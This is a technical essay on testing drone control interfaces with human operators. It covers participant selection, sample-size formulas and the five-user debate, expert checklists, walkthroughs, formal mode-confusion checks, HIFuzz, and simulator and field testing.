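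Newer studies pay more attention to these connections. *Over a decade of UAV incidents* (Grindley, Phillips and colleagues, 2024) found a human factor in 42 of 77 accidents to medium and large drones, and many of these involved poor decisions associated with the technology in use. Designers can't tell from such an association which display to change, but they at least know to look at the equipment. *Flying uncharted skies* (Jackson, Salmon and Read, 2025) maps Australian drone events as a network of contributory factors.

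El Safany and Bromfield found that nobody tried to recover the drone in 55% of the accidents. Some pilots had no time or had lost sight of the drone, while others got no warning and didn't realise they had lost control. A scenario that begins by announcing the failure would not reproduce these last cases, so the first expected action should often be noticing the failure.

### What accident records miss

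Williams claimed in a 2004 accident summary that an analysis of the interfaces and procedures could have anticipated many of the accidents. The Altair and Nogales accidents support this. But Williams made the judgment in hindsight and did not test it by analysing a new drone and waiting to see what happened. The records were also sparse. Military drones were cheap compared with crewed aircraft and got less investigation, the Army had until recently treated them as ground vehicles, and some accidents were explained in a single sentence. Civil records also have gaps. Private flights made up only 3% of the accidents in El Safany and Bromfield's study, and they suspect that many private owners don't report accidents.

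The larger gap is incidents that didn't end in a crash. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed drone pilots two at a time about hazards and errors they had experienced, and had collected about 40 incidents when they presented the work. In one, a ground crew was checking before take-off that control could pass between two stations. Pilots normally transferred control in the air, with the receiving station's engine power set to 80%. The crew used the same setting on the ground, without the parking brake on, and the aircraft jumped over its wheel chocks.

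Another crew had assigned a payload function to a button labelled "parachute drop". They found out during a pilot's proficiency check that the button also cut the engine back to idle, and the pilot had to fly the drone out of a dive. A third pilot routinely pressed a red emergency button on the ground to turn off the system that keeps the aircraft stable, then once pressed it in flight, meaning to lower the wheels. Each of these incidents would make a good scenario, and because the crews recovered, the incidents might never have appeared in an accident file.

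Scenario writers can just as easily miss successful interventions. In *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues asked nine pilots of medium and large drones to each describe two events that had not ended badly, one in which they had stepped in and one in which the system had prompted them to. Three of the nine had stepped in because they noticed a failure that the system had not yet reported, and two had corrected mistakes in their own inputs. Four of the nine system-prompted events involved a failed air data sensor. When describing the prompted events, pilots talked a good deal about trying to work out what was wrong before deciding what to do. Nine volunteers can't show how common any of this is, but their accounts describe what operators saw and did when things went right, which a scenario writer needs to define the expected action.

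Some errors leave no trace. The Orca's safety controller stored no data, and the drone recorded the controller's signals only when in range. If the safety pilot had left the switch at "disarm" on an earlier trip and corrected it before the drone came back into range, the drone's recordings would not show the mistake.

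## Choosing the operators, and how many

A scenario can expose a misunderstanding only if a participant might have it. An engineer who knows why the Orca should ignore some "disarm" signals will check the switch before take-off, and the test will pass. So testers have to decide who takes part, and how many, before running a scenario.

### What "representative" has to cover

Pagan, Astwood and Phillips (2014), in *Operator Qualification Differences between Manned and Unmanned Aerial System (UAS)*, describe two very different routes to becoming a drone operator in the US Navy and Marine Corps. Drones such as the Triton and the Fire Scout required fully qualified pilots, who each took years and about $1 million to train. The Shadow's operators were enlisted personnel with no aviation background and ten weeks' training. If both groups will use a control station, the test should include both.

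An operator's experience on other systems matters as well as their total hours. The pilot at Nogales was used to levers that did not need matching, and a newcomer without that habit might have looked at the lever. Recruiters should ask which drones, aircraft and games a person has used, how recently, and what similar-looking controls did on those systems.

Self-ratings of experience are a weaker substitute. *IGUANA* (Victor, Krisanty and colleagues, 2025) tested a mixed-reality headset interface for a small consumer drone with ten people, who rated their own experience of drones, headsets and twin-stick controllers from 1 (beginner) to 5 (expert). On that scale, a weekend flyer and a professional surveyor might both choose 4. Within the range of operators the product is for, the sample should include the least experienced people the operating organisation would let fly alone. It should also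 include some very experienced operators, who are more likely to skip a checklist they think they know.

Working conditions are easy to overlook because they don't appear on a CV. Pagan and colleagues note that military drone crews may work long, rotating or overnight shifts. A rested volunteer at ten in the morning is a poor stand-in for someone in the ninth hour of a night shift. Clothing and language also matter. A technician in winter gloves may not be able to press a small "cancel" button on a touchscreen. An operator who thinks in metres can misread a height in feet, and an abbreviation such as "RTL" is harder to understand in a second language.

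Crew structure matters too, so testers should pair people the way the operating organisation's roster does. EASA's *Information Session on Human Factors in rotorcraft design and certification* (2021) is a set of slides for helicopter makers from the European Union's aviation safety agency. It asks for a varied sample of crews who represent the future users, and rules out assessments with a single crew, except for some simpler small helicopters and less significant design changes. The slides don't cover drones, but drone crews also differ in how well they work together. Two people who have flown together for a year may catch mistakes from each other's tone of voice that two strangers would miss.

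No sample can match the users in every respect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises makers of medical devices on this problem in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), which revises guidance from 2016. In the 2016 version, the FDA told manufacturers to concentrate on characteristics that could particularly influence how people use the device. A team testing a drone could ask, for each characteristic, whether they can name a mistake that people with that characteristic would make more often. They would then take account of whether operators wear gloves, but could usually ignore their home towns.

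### Convenient participants

The company's own engineers are the easiest people to recruit, but they know the system too well. The FDA tells manufacturers not to use employees in validation tests unless all the real users are employees, as they might be for specialised repair work.

Test pilots are harder to turn down because they know aviation and can describe a problem precisely, and they are useful as expert reviewers earlier in the work. But their job has taught them to expect failures and keep flying through them, so they may cope with a display that would defeat an ordinary operator. If a test pilot says "I had to think about that one," the cause may be a fault that would lead a surveyor to crash the drone.

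Students can hide an interface's faults, because they are often quick with unfamiliar software and have no employer to answer to if the drone crashes. They may also create false faults by stumbling over terms that any trained operator knows. Enthusiasts picked by the sales department tend to like the product and have already learned to work around its oddities. The FDA warns of formative tests whose participants are "unrealistically well trained, capable, or careful", and these enthusiasts could be all three.

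### Pilots, gamers and novices at the same tasks

A few studies have compared different groups on the same drone task, and they disagree about which group does best. *A Study of Human-Machine Interface (HMI) Learnability for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Haritos, 2017) tested an industry-standard drone interface with 45 people, some with no flying experience and others with private or commercial pilot's licences. The commercial pilots performed best. The groups' completion rates differed significantly on the third trial, which suggests that a test with only one attempt per person might have missed the difference.

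Pagan and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by McKinley, McIntire and Funke in which video game players did as well as pilots or significantly better on a set of tasks that included a simulated Predator landing. Interviews in a follow-up study suggested one reason: fighter pilots judge an aircraft's performance partly by feel and peripheral vision, skills they don't use at a drone console.

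*Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions* (Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues, 2017) compared operators' judgment rather than their handling of the aircraft. Sixty gamers, private pilots and professional pilots supervised a simulated cargo drone and made 21 decisions at three levels of danger. The professionals and the gamers were the most confident, but the gamers were less overconfident. In the more dangerous decisions, accuracy and confidence were lower and matched each other less closely. A test made up of easy decisions would therefore overstate the judgment of any group. A confident yes to "did you understand what it was doing?" is also likely to be more reliable from some groups than from others.

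Accidents on the Predator and the Shadow are weak evidence that pilots make worse drone operators, because the two drones differ in much more than who flew them. Pagan and colleagues lean toward that conclusion, citing the higher share of human-factors accidents on the Predator, which pilots flew, than on the Shadow, which enlisted operators flew. But their own analysis also found a large overlap in skills, with 38 of the 42 abilities that Navy drone pilots rated as important also being important for pilots of crewed aircraft.

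For someone testing an interface, the disagreement matters more than which group ranked first, because the ranking seems to depend on whether the task resembles flying, gaming or making decisions. A company that tests only with ex-airline pilots and then sells to police forces has not measured how well its interface suits police operators.

### How much training to give first

Participants who have never seen the system will make mistakes that training would have prevented. EASA therefore assumes in its slides that crew members in an assessment hold the right qualifications and have trained on the equipment. The manufacturer is responsible for ensuring that they know the system well enough that unfamiliarity doesn't bias the result. It must also make its criteria for selecting evaluators available to the agency.

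In the headset study, participants hadn't practised enough to show whether one of the controls was poor or just unfamiliar. The control was a virtual ball that they pushed through the air to steer the drone. Participants found the short tutorial insufficient for learning the hand movements, and seven of the ten believed that with practice the ball could become as easy to use as an ordinary controller. But people also complained that they couldn't feel the ball, which may make it a poor control even with practice.

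Too much training can do just as much harm. If an instructor explains the power-line drone's return to launch ten minutes before the test, every participant will recognise the "RTL" label, and the test will miss a fault that real customers will encounter. Under the FDA's rule, training should resemble what real users will get in content, format and delivery. If most users will get none, participants should get none. Some time should also pass between training and testing, because people forget. An hour's lunch break is sometimes enough, but other tests need a gap of a day or more.

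These two positions are mostly compatible. EASA can assume thorough training because helicopter pilots in Europe need a type rating, a qualification for the particular model. It notes that the US doesn't require one for small helicopters, and that this may call for a different approach. Training varies even more among drone operators. The crew of a large military drone will have taken a formal course, while the buyer of a small one may have had no training beyond a video.

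It is reasonable to give participants the real course, wait, and then check that each one can fly a normal trip unaided, including a hold and a resume. If someone can't, the team should find out whether that person is undertrained or the course is at fault. Training should spend only as much time on emergencies as the real course does. The team can also tell participants beforehand how the session will run and where the simulator is unrealistic, but EASA's slides rule out briefing them on the failures to come.

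### The discovery formula

Suppose that each operator has the same chance, p, of exposing a particular fault during a session. The chance that one operator misses it is 1 − p. If the operators don't influence one another, the chance that all n of them miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one exposes it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.31, the chance that five operators all miss the fault is 0.69^5, or about 0.16, so there is an 84% chance that at least one finds it. With p = 0.05, that chance is only 23%. The number of operators needed for a 90% chance is log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − p), rounded up.

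| Chance that one operator exposes the fault | Found by 5 operators | Found by 15 operators | Operators needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 99.6% | 7 |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 22 |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 45 |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 230 |

The 31% comes from *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users* (Nielsen, 2000), a short article that popularized testing with five users. It was the average across a large number of projects that Nielsen and Thomas Landauer had studied. If every fault in a design has the same p, the formula also gives the share of all faults that a test will find. Nielsen used it to get 85%, rounded up slightly, for five users.

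Faults vary widely in p. If half the faults in an interface have p = 0.57 and the other half have p = 0.05, the average is still 0.31. Five operators will find nearly all of the first half but only 23% of the second, or about 61% of the total, well short of the 84% that the formula gives using the average. Fifteen operators will find about 77%, where the formula gives 99.6%. The easy faults turn up repeatedly, which raises the average but doesn't help find the hard ones. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* gives a more defensible version of the rule, in which five users reveal 85% of the problems that affect more than a third of users and just a few of the rest.

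Operators can also differ in their chance of encountering a fault. If a fault affects half of all novices and no experts, p is 0.5 in a sample of novices and zero in a sample of experts, so testing more experts will not reveal it.

Independence can also fail in less obvious ways. Five operators who took the same course may share the instructor's mistaken belief about what "hold" does, and behave more like one operator than five. If the fault lies in how two pilots coordinate, as with the Orca's switches, the sample size is the number of crews, so ten people in five crews give n = 5. One fault can also keep an operator from encountering another. For example, an operator who can't find the "resume" button may never reach the part of the flight where the link drops.

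### The dispute over five users

Critics soon produced tests in which five users found far less than 85% of the problems. *Reviewing and Extending the Five-User Assumption* (Borsci, Macredie and colleagues, 2013) traces the argument. In a study of four websites with 49 users, reported in 2001, Spool and Schroeder needed considerably more than five users to find 85% of the problems. A later study by Lindgaard and Chattratichart found only 35%. Borsci and colleagues also looked at 50 works that cited Nielsen and Landauer's original paper after 2001. Nineteen were critical of the five-user assumption, and the other 31 adopted it, many after acknowledging its limits.

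The most influential evidence is a resampling study, *Beyond the five-user assumption* (Faulkner, 2003). Faulkner tested 60 people, then drew random sets from them to see what a smaller test would have found. The software was a weekly time sheet system, according to Fox (2015), and Faulkner drew 100 sets of five. The FDA's 2016 guidance reprints the results, which are percentages of all the known problems.

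| Users in each set | Worst set found | Average set found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 86% |
| 10 | 82% | 95% |
| 15 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 95% | 98% |
| 30 | 97% | 99% |

(Faulkner's abstract gives 80% for the worst set of ten.)

Nielsen's estimate was about right on average, but the results varied widely between sets of five participants. One set found 99% of the problems and another found 55%. A team that runs a single test can't tell whether it has found nearly all the problems or only about half.

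Borsci and colleagues complain that other researchers can't check Faulkner's data. A bigger limitation for drones is that "all the known problems" means only the problems that at least one of the 60 people ran into. A fault with p = 0.01 has a 55% chance of affecting none of the 60, in which case it would be missing from the table. That hardly matters for a time sheet, but the faults that one drone operator in a hundred runs into include some that cause accidents.

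Counting faults also gives a confusing icon the same weight as an accidental engine shutdown. Woolrych and Cockton (2001), in *Why and when five test users aren't enough*, reexamined some of their own data and found that the formula held for simple counts, but that five users could have given highly misleading results once they considered the problems' frequency and severity.

Nielsen and his critics are partly arguing about different things. Nielsen recommended testing five users per round, over several rounds, to improve a design. The critics mostly showed that one round with five users doesn't find every problem, which Nielsen had also said. The harm comes from people who cite his number but run only one round.

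A team can estimate p from its own first round instead of borrowing 0.31. The raw estimate is too high because it leaves out faults that nobody has hit yet. Borsci and colleagues describe Lewis's correction, which averages two reduced estimates. The first divides the raw p by 1 plus the share of faults seen only once, since many one-off sightings suggest that more faults remain. The second subtracts 1/n from the raw p and multiplies the result by 1 − 1/n.

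If five operators find ten faults in 20 sightings, the raw p is 20 ÷ (5 × 10) = 0.40, which would mean they had found 92% of the faults. But if six of the ten were seen only once, the two reduced estimates of p are 0.40 ÷ 1.6 = 0.25 and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. Their average is about 0.2, which lowers the estimated share found to roughly 68%. This p is still an average over faults that are not equally easy to find, so even 68% may be optimistic.

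### Fifteen from each group

For validation tests of medical devices, the FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks with the device or differ in ways likely to affect how they use it. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the August 2026 revision of the guidance left the agency's core expectations unchanged, including its call for representative users from each distinct group.

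The evidence for the FDA's minimum of 15 participants is weaker than its official status suggests. In its 2016 text, the FDA rejects the discovery formula, saying that none of its assumptions reflects the real world and that a statistically correct sample size would be extremely difficult to calculate. It then cites Faulkner's result for sets of 15 and calls 15 a "practical minimum". The rule, which applies to devices such as infusion pumps, therefore rests largely on a test of a time sheet program. The minimum is still useful because it stops manufacturers from validating a device with only four nurses, and the FDA adds that some devices may need more participants.

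This guidance is not binding on drone companies, but its idea of distinct groups applies well to them. The Orca's remote pilot, safety pilot and pad manager have different controls and tasks, so they would count as three groups. Fifteen of each makes 45 people, though they could take part as 15 crews of three. If the customers include both former airline pilots and people with a week's training, the number may double.

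Nielsen recommends far fewer users, three or four per group for two groups and three per group for three or more. This recommendation serves a different purpose, since it is for formative rounds. It also relies on the groups overlapping, so that one group may reveal a problem the other missed. That works for parents and children using the same website, but less well for a remote pilot and a safety pilot, who may have no screen in common.

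### Several small rounds or one large one

With a budget for 15 participants, Nielsen recommends running three rounds of five and fixing the design after each. Fifteen operators are equally likely to expose a fault that stays in the design whether they are tested in one round or three, but separate rounds also let the team test its fixes. Five operators have an 84% chance of finding a common fault. Once the team fixes it, the next five show whether the fix worked and whether it caused a new problem. Fixing the obvious faults also lets later operators get far enough to encounter deeper ones. In a single round of 15, the last ten operators mostly repeat what the first five showed, and nobody tests the fixes.

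For a fault with p = 0.05, most of this advantage disappears. The first round finds it only 23% of the time, and all three together find it 54% of the time, the same as a single large round. If it first appears in round three, no operators are left to test the fix. Even when it appears in round one, later rounds can't easily confirm the fix. If the fix did nothing, five new operators would still have a 77% chance of seeing no failure, compared with 16% for a common fault. Redesigning between rounds also means that fewer operators test each new version. At most ten operators can encounter a rare fault introduced in round two, and only five can encounter one introduced in round three.

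### When there are only a dozen operators

Many drones have few trained operators, and most of them are busy. Using the same people repeatedly is efficient, but they learn the test. In the headset study, each participant flew with both the new interface and an ordinary controller. Half started with the new interface and half with the controller, so that practice would help both systems equally. Victor and colleagues still warn that learning may have favoured whichever system came second, and suggest separate groups for future studies.

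Alternating the order helps even less in tests of surprise events, because a person can be surprised by the same lost link only once. The sample size for each event is therefore the number of people who haven't encountered it before. An operator who returns for a second round can say whether the new "RTL" label fixes last month's confusion, but can't show whether a newcomer would understand it.

Fresh operators therefore need to be rationed. A team with twelve could bring in four new people for each of three rounds and invite earlier participants back only for tasks where practice is realistic, such as planning a route. Each new person could face two or three different rare events, once each. The most dangerous event should appear in every round. If one operator in five would misread it, the chance of seeing at least one misreading is 59% with four operators and 93% with all twelve, provided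 that the relevant part of the interface hasn't changed between rounds.

When the sample is small, causing a difficult situation on purpose exposes more faults than recruiting a few extra operators. The chance p that an operator exposes a fault is the chance that the situation arises times the chance that the operator then gets it wrong. If a link drops at the awkward moment in one of every 20 ordinary sessions, and half of all operators misread what follows, p is 0.025 and five operators have a 12% chance of exposing the fault. If the tester cuts the link at that moment in every session, p becomes 0.5 and the chance rises to 97%.

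Triggering a failure can't make operators more likely to misread the display once the failure happens. If only one operator in 20 would misread the display after the link drops, the team still needs 45 operators for a 90% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Triggers can even make the mistake less likely, because people who meet a failure in every session start watching for the next one. Some sessions should therefore include a long quiet stretch before the trigger, and a few should include no failure at all, even though this uses up operators the team can hardly spare.

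## Working up from desk review to simulator to flight

Trained operators are scarce, and a given event can surprise each of them only once, so a team shouldn't use them to find faults that a desk review could have caught. It makes sense to start with methods that need no operators, then move to a simulator, and fly last. Each step towards real flight costs more but exposes some faults that the cheaper steps miss.

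### Expert review against a checklist

In an expert review, human factors specialists check an interface against a list of design rules. *Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (Zhang, 2017) describes such a list for drones, M-GEDIS-UAV, with 290 criteria from published standards. The reviewer marks each one "yes", "no" or "not applicable". For example, an operator should be able to reach any option in a complex menu within four steps, and destructive commands such as "delete" should be at the bottom.

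The criteria fall into small groups, such as menu structure, under nine headings that include text, alarms, and map and navigation. A group's score is the number of yes answers divided by the total number of yes and no answers. Each heading's score is the average of its group scores, and the overall score, between 0 and 1, is the average of the heading scores.

The yes-or-no format was a reaction to an earlier checklist, from *Supervisory Control Interface Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, that had users rate broader features from "not appropriate" to "appropriate". Zhang objected that such ratings depend on the reviewer's eyesight, tastes and mood. The earlier checklist's developers had used it to score a ground station at 3.8 out of 5, then proposed changes that raised the score to 5. This showed that the new design matched their checklist, but not that operators would make fewer mistakes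 with it.

Reviewers disagreed at first, even though the criteria called for yes-or-no answers. Three human factors experts and a group of novices watched videos of routine tasks in Mission Planner, a ground station program, and scored it separately. Each expert needed between two and two and a half hours. The experts' agreement was 0.429 and the novices' was 0.204, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is a common minimum. Most of the disagreement was about which criteria applied to Mission Planner. After the experts settled that question together and scored the interface again separately, their agreement rose to 0.834. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same interface twice, but reviewers should still agree on which criteria apply before scoring separately.

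Zhang also tested whether the scores predict anything about operators. Forty-eight people unfamiliar with flying drones each used one of three versions of the Mission Planner interface in a simulated mission. They answered questions about the drone and the mission as they went, and rated their workload from 0 to 100.

| Version | Checklist score | Questions answered correctly | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|
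| Enhanced | 0.86 | 95% | 38 |
| Baseline | 0.78 | 91% | 44 |
| Degraded | 0.67 | 82% | 49 |

The versions are in the expected order in every column. But Zhang had used the checklist to design them, and the enhanced version also had extra automation, such as a button that gave the coordinates of any point the user clicked. The difference in workload between the other two versions was not statistically significant. Across individuals, the checklist score accounted for only about 4% of the variation in workload ratings when the drone flew slowly, and 15% when it flew fast.

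The list of "no" answers is more useful than the total because there is no established pass mark and averaging hides serious faults. The degraded version scored 0.33 for alarms and 0.26 for map and navigation, but 0.67 overall. Asking users to grade the display was no better. On a ten-point scale where 1 is excellent, some participants gave the enhanced version an 8, which means that redesign is mandatory, and some gave the degraded version a 1.

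A reviewer would probably catch the small "RTL" label on the imaginary power-line drone's interface. Another criterion requires the software to acknowledge a menu selection whenever its effect isn't immediately visible. A reviewer who also applied it to the map would catch the waypoint drag that did nothing. But a reviewer who checks only routine tasks will miss the screen that appears when the link comes back ten seconds too late. The team can move on once it has fixed the problem behind each "no" or written down why it can stay.

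### Cognitive walkthrough

In a cognitive walkthrough, reviewers go through a task one step at a time and discuss what the operator would see, know and do at each step. *A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, by Smith, Sadler and colleagues, applies the method to a food delivery service that NASA was studying with Uber, in which one person would supervise nine small drones over San Diego.

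Ten people with experience of flying crewed aircraft, drones or both each joined a video call of about 90 minutes, in which a researcher showed them slides of a proposed control station. The sessions involved no flights and no interactive interface. Participants went through a routine delivery, a battery failure on one drone, an airspace closure that affected four drones, and the closure and battery failure together. Each slide showed the display the operator should be looking at and the action the operator was expected to take.

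The participants wanted more information about the batteries, weather, terrain and nearby traffic. They also wanted more ways to intervene, such as making a drone hover or land in an emergency. Having a second operator in reserve and passing drones from one operator to another came up repeatedly, although the researchers hadn't planned to pursue either subject. A set of slides was enough to draw out this useful feedback, and some of the display ideas went into a simulation the following spring.

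The participants' ratings deserve less trust. Eight of the ten said the combined emergency needed immediate action, yet the typical participant gave 6 out of 7 both for the time available and for workload being low enough to respond. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the leisurely pace and to the slides having shown participants the remedies. The same weakness affects the participants' estimates of how many drones one person could manage, which ranged from 5 to 20 and averaged 13. The slides also could not settle a disagreement about how much to display. One participant said, "You can't have too much information," while another wanted to take in the whole display at a glance.

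In a stricter walkthrough, the researcher would hide the right answer, show only the screen, and ask participants what the drone is doing, what they would do next, and how they would know it had worked. The safety pilot in the Orca accident could not have answered the last question well, because the switch gave no response while the drone was at the farm. The walkthrough would reveal this fault before anyone builds a simulator.

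A walkthrough can't show whether operators would forget a step when busy. It also can't show whether they would notice a warning on their own, because the researcher puts it in front of them. Once every step in the written scenarios has a clear action and a visible sign of success, showing people more slides is unlikely to help much.

### Formal checking for mode confusion

Walkthroughs cover only the sequences that somebody thought to write down. In formal verification, a computer checks every possible sequence in a mathematical model of the system. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2013) review the use of this method to check interfaces for usability, potential mode confusion and safety.

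In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann model the machine's behaviour, the user's task, the user's own model of the machine, and the interface between user and machine. One of the incidents behind this work came from an airline pilot whose autopilot had dropped its instruction to level off. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute, slowly enough that neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude.

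The power-line drone is simple enough to check by hand. Ignore the "hold" mode and give the drone four states:

- on route with the link up
- on route with the link down
- returning with the link down
- returning with the link up

As before, the drone starts returning once the link has been down for 30 seconds, and keeps returning until somebody cancels.

We can now model an operator who hasn't read the manual and doesn't notice the "RTL" label as having two possible beliefs. The operator believes the drone is "out of contact" when the warning icon appears and "on route" when it vanishes. Nothing on the screen marks the end of the 30 seconds, so the drone's state changes then but the operator's belief doesn't.

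The analyst also has to define when the operator's belief agrees with the drone's state. "Out of contact" agrees with either state in which the link is down, because the operator assumes nothing about where the drone is heading. "On route" agrees only if the drone is on its route. The search starts with the belief and state in agreement, tries every event that could happen next, and repeats this from each new combination of state and belief until no new combinations remain.

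| Event | Drone | Operator's belief | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | On route, link up | On route | Yes |
| Link drops | On route, link down | Out of contact | Yes |
| 30 seconds pass | Returning, link down | Out of contact | Yes |
| Link comes back | Returning, link up | On route | No |

If the link comes back within the 30 seconds, the drone and the operator's belief both return to the starting combination, so that path needs no further search. Of the eight combinations of four states and two beliefs, only the four in the table can occur, and one of them is a mode confusion. The table gives the shortest sequence that causes the confusion, which a tester can use directly as the trigger for a scenario.

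Modelling the operator matters here. According to *Human-Automation Interaction Design for Adaptive Cruise Control Systems of Ground Vehicles*, most analyses of this kind model the interface and check properties of its behaviour. For the power-line drone, such a check might test whether the screen shows "RTL" whenever the drone is returning, and the interface would pass because it does.

Degani, Heymann and Moodi mention two kinds of remedy, improving the display or improving the operator's mental model. For example, the designer could add a banner that reads "Returning home: press cancel to resume route" when the link comes back. The analyst then adds a third belief, "coming home", which the banner produces, and the search now finds no disagreement.

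But this result holds only for an operator who reads the banner. If the analyst models an operator who misses it, perhaps because a helicopter is crossing the area, the original disagreement returns. Chambers and colleagues object more generally that in a field as new as small drones, models of how people will use and misuse a system are unlikely to be complete or correct. A formal check can prove that the modeled operator will not be confused, but the tester has to find out whether real operators resemble the modeled one.

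The check also covers only a model of the design, whereas the Orca fell because a filter interfered with the design. The method therefore works best as an easy way to find sequences to try on the real software. A team can reasonably move on when the only remaining disagreements depend on the operator missing or forgetting something, and the team has turned each of them into a scenario.

### HIFuzz: from simulated operators to real ones

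Fuzz testing finds software faults by feeding a program many varied inputs, including ones no sensible user would choose. HIFuzz, which Chambers and colleagues built after their drone climbed to 734 feet, applies this method to what people do with a drone's controls. A formal check is meant to prove that a model is sound, whereas HIFuzz is designed to provoke failures in a system presumed to be flawed.

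Each test is a short script that a computer can run and a person can read. In one example, the drone takes off under its own control in a 20-knot wind from the north while the remote pilot pushes the throttle stick up. Once the drone is flying, the pilot switches it to stabilized mode, and then a mission commander at a computer presses "return to launch". Every action has preconditions, so the test software waits until the drone is in the right mode and stage of flight before calling for that action. If those conditions never arise, the test is invalid and provides no evidence about the drone.

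Chambers and colleagues decided what to vary by reading 272 problem reports from their own project and choosing two incidents. One was the 734-foot climb. In the other, a pilot took over in stabilized mode with the throttle down, and the drone wobbled and landed hard. They varied the mode, stage of flight, throttle position, wind, geofence settings and the pilot's action, which gave about 160,524 combinations before varying the exact timing.

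The first level of testing replaces people with a program that sends the flight controller the same commands a pilot's transmitter would. Chambers and colleagues ran 700 tests this way, about 0.4% of the combinations, and flagged any flight that went too high, lasted too long, landed too fast or failed to finish properly.

At the first gateway, the team then selected the tests that were worth a person's time. Software sorted the 700 results into nine clusters of similar tests. From each cluster with an abnormal result, the team took the abnormal test nearest the centre, then added some unusual cases from the edges. The selection took about an hour and left 29 tests.

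At the second level, a person holds a real transmitter while the drone is still simulated. Two members of the research team ran all 29 tests. One managed the simulator, and the other acted as remote pilot, following phone prompts on what to do and when. Four researchers then judged the results. They agreed immediately on 17 tests, discussed the other 12, and classed 19 of the 29 as problematic.

Three tests of the switch that stops the motors show why the results were hard to judge. In one, the drone landed immediately, as it should. In another, it flew back to its launch point, which was safe but not what the pilot had commanded. In the third, the onboard autopilot conflicted with the pilot's command and the simulated drone crashed.

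That tug-of-war was one of two faults nobody on the team had suspected. The other was a transmitter switch position that put the drone into a mode in which it ignored the transmitter. Other tests exposed more familiar problems, including badly placed sticks (in five of the 29), missing emergency settings, and mode changes that the drone made without alerting the pilot. In one run, the pilot switched to stabilized mode during a climb, and the drone kept climbing to 377 metres before the tester commanded it to land.

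The second gateway is a safety review. The team analyses the hazards of each test, fixes what it can, repeats the test in the simulator to check the fix, and plans how to run it safely outdoors. The test moves to the third level, with real people and real drones, only after this review. When Chambers and colleagues wrote the paper, two tests had reached this gateway. They reported one field test, which confirmed that their redesigned take-off worked on a real drone.

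The first gateway is designed to favour flights that went wrong, so 19 problematic tests out of 29 is not an error rate. More importantly, the pilot was a researcher following prompts, so the tests show what the drone does after a particular mistake, but not how often an ordinary operator would make it or whether that operator would notice and recover. The study also covered only one role and the team's own system. HIFuzz is a good way to find dangerous responses to human mistakes, but a team would then need to test representative operators, without prompts, to find out which of those mistakes people actually make.

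### Can a program stand in for the operator?

The simulated pilots in HIFuzz press buttons on cue and have no beliefs about the drone, so Chambers and colleagues still had to imagine how a real person would see and respond to each flight. They needed tests with real pilots to trace the wrongly positioned throttle sticks to stress.

A language model could simulate an operator more realistically by reading the screen, describing what the drone appears to be doing and choosing the next action. This might be useful for rehearsing a scenario or finding confusing wording before any participant arrives. But a model trained on drone manuals may, like the designer, interpret "RTL" correctly when a new customer wouldn't. Running the same model a hundred times also isn't equivalent to testing a hundred people, since the runs may all miss the same problems.

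A team can find out whether a simulated operator hits the same faults as representative operators by giving both the same scenarios and comparing the results fault by fault. The faults that people hit and the model missed matter most, because they would reach customers if the model replaced the people. Until a team has made that comparison for its own interface, a simulated run without faults doesn't justify skipping tests with real operators.

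### How far to trust the simulator

Most sessions with representative operators should take place in a simulator, where they can face a lost link, an engine failure or a collision course without danger, and testers can repeat the event exactly for the next person. A simulator is valid for a test if it reproduces whatever could change the result, so the same simulator can be valid for one scenario but not another. For a test of the "RTL" label, accurate radio-link timing is important, but realistic scenery is unnecessary.

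Delay is easy to leave out of a simulator by accident. If the simulated drone responds instantly, operators won't wonder whether a command got through, and those flying by hand won't overcorrect. The team can measure the delay on real flights, including how much it varies, and build it into the simulator.

Sensors in a simulator may also be too accurate. In August 2023, a drone belonging to Chambers and colleagues misjudged its altitude and flew home towards a waypoint alarmingly close to the ground, until the pilot took over. A simulator whose altimeter is always right would not give an operator the chance to catch such an error.

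Other faults depend on the hardware. For several months, the same team's drones had a take-off fault that appeared in about one of every seven real take-offs and never in the simulator. By the discovery formula, a single flight has a 14% chance of showing such a fault, and a team needs 15 take-offs for a 90% chance of seeing it. The team needs the same number after a repair, because one successful flight is almost no evidence that an intermittent fault is gone.

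Connecting a real flight controller to the simulator (hardware-in-the-loop) closes part of the gap between simulation and flight. Chambers and colleagues plan to do this because the software linking their transmitter to the simulator made the second level less realistic than they intended. Testers can also check the simulator by flying a few routine missions both in it and in the air, then comparing the recorded paths, delays and alerts. If these differ noticeably on an easy flight, there is little reason to trust how the simulator represents an emergency.

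### Taking the test outdoors

Operators outdoors have to read a screen in sunlight and hear alerts over wind, motors and other people's radio calls, knowing that a mistake could break something or hurt somebody. A team can test some of these conditions without flying. If they carry the control station into a bright field and run the simulator on it, they can learn in an afternoon whether the warning colours disappear in the glare. It is harder to reproduce real risk, or the way a crew coordinates when it has an actual aircraft to launch.

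NASA's field tests of a traffic-management system for small drones show both the value of live flights and their limits as experiments. Dao, Martin and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Early Ground Control Station Configurations for Interacting with a UAS* that 11 crews, nine of them from industry, flew near an airport in Nevada over five days. Most of the crews' members regularly worked together. Up to five drones flew at once, and the scenarios included intruding aircraft and route changes.

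In some crews, one person ran both the ground station and the link to the traffic-management system. In others, two people split these jobs, and the one receiving traffic messages sometimes had to wait for a gap in the other's procedures before passing them on. This delayed some take-offs, a problem that testing either screen alone would not reveal.

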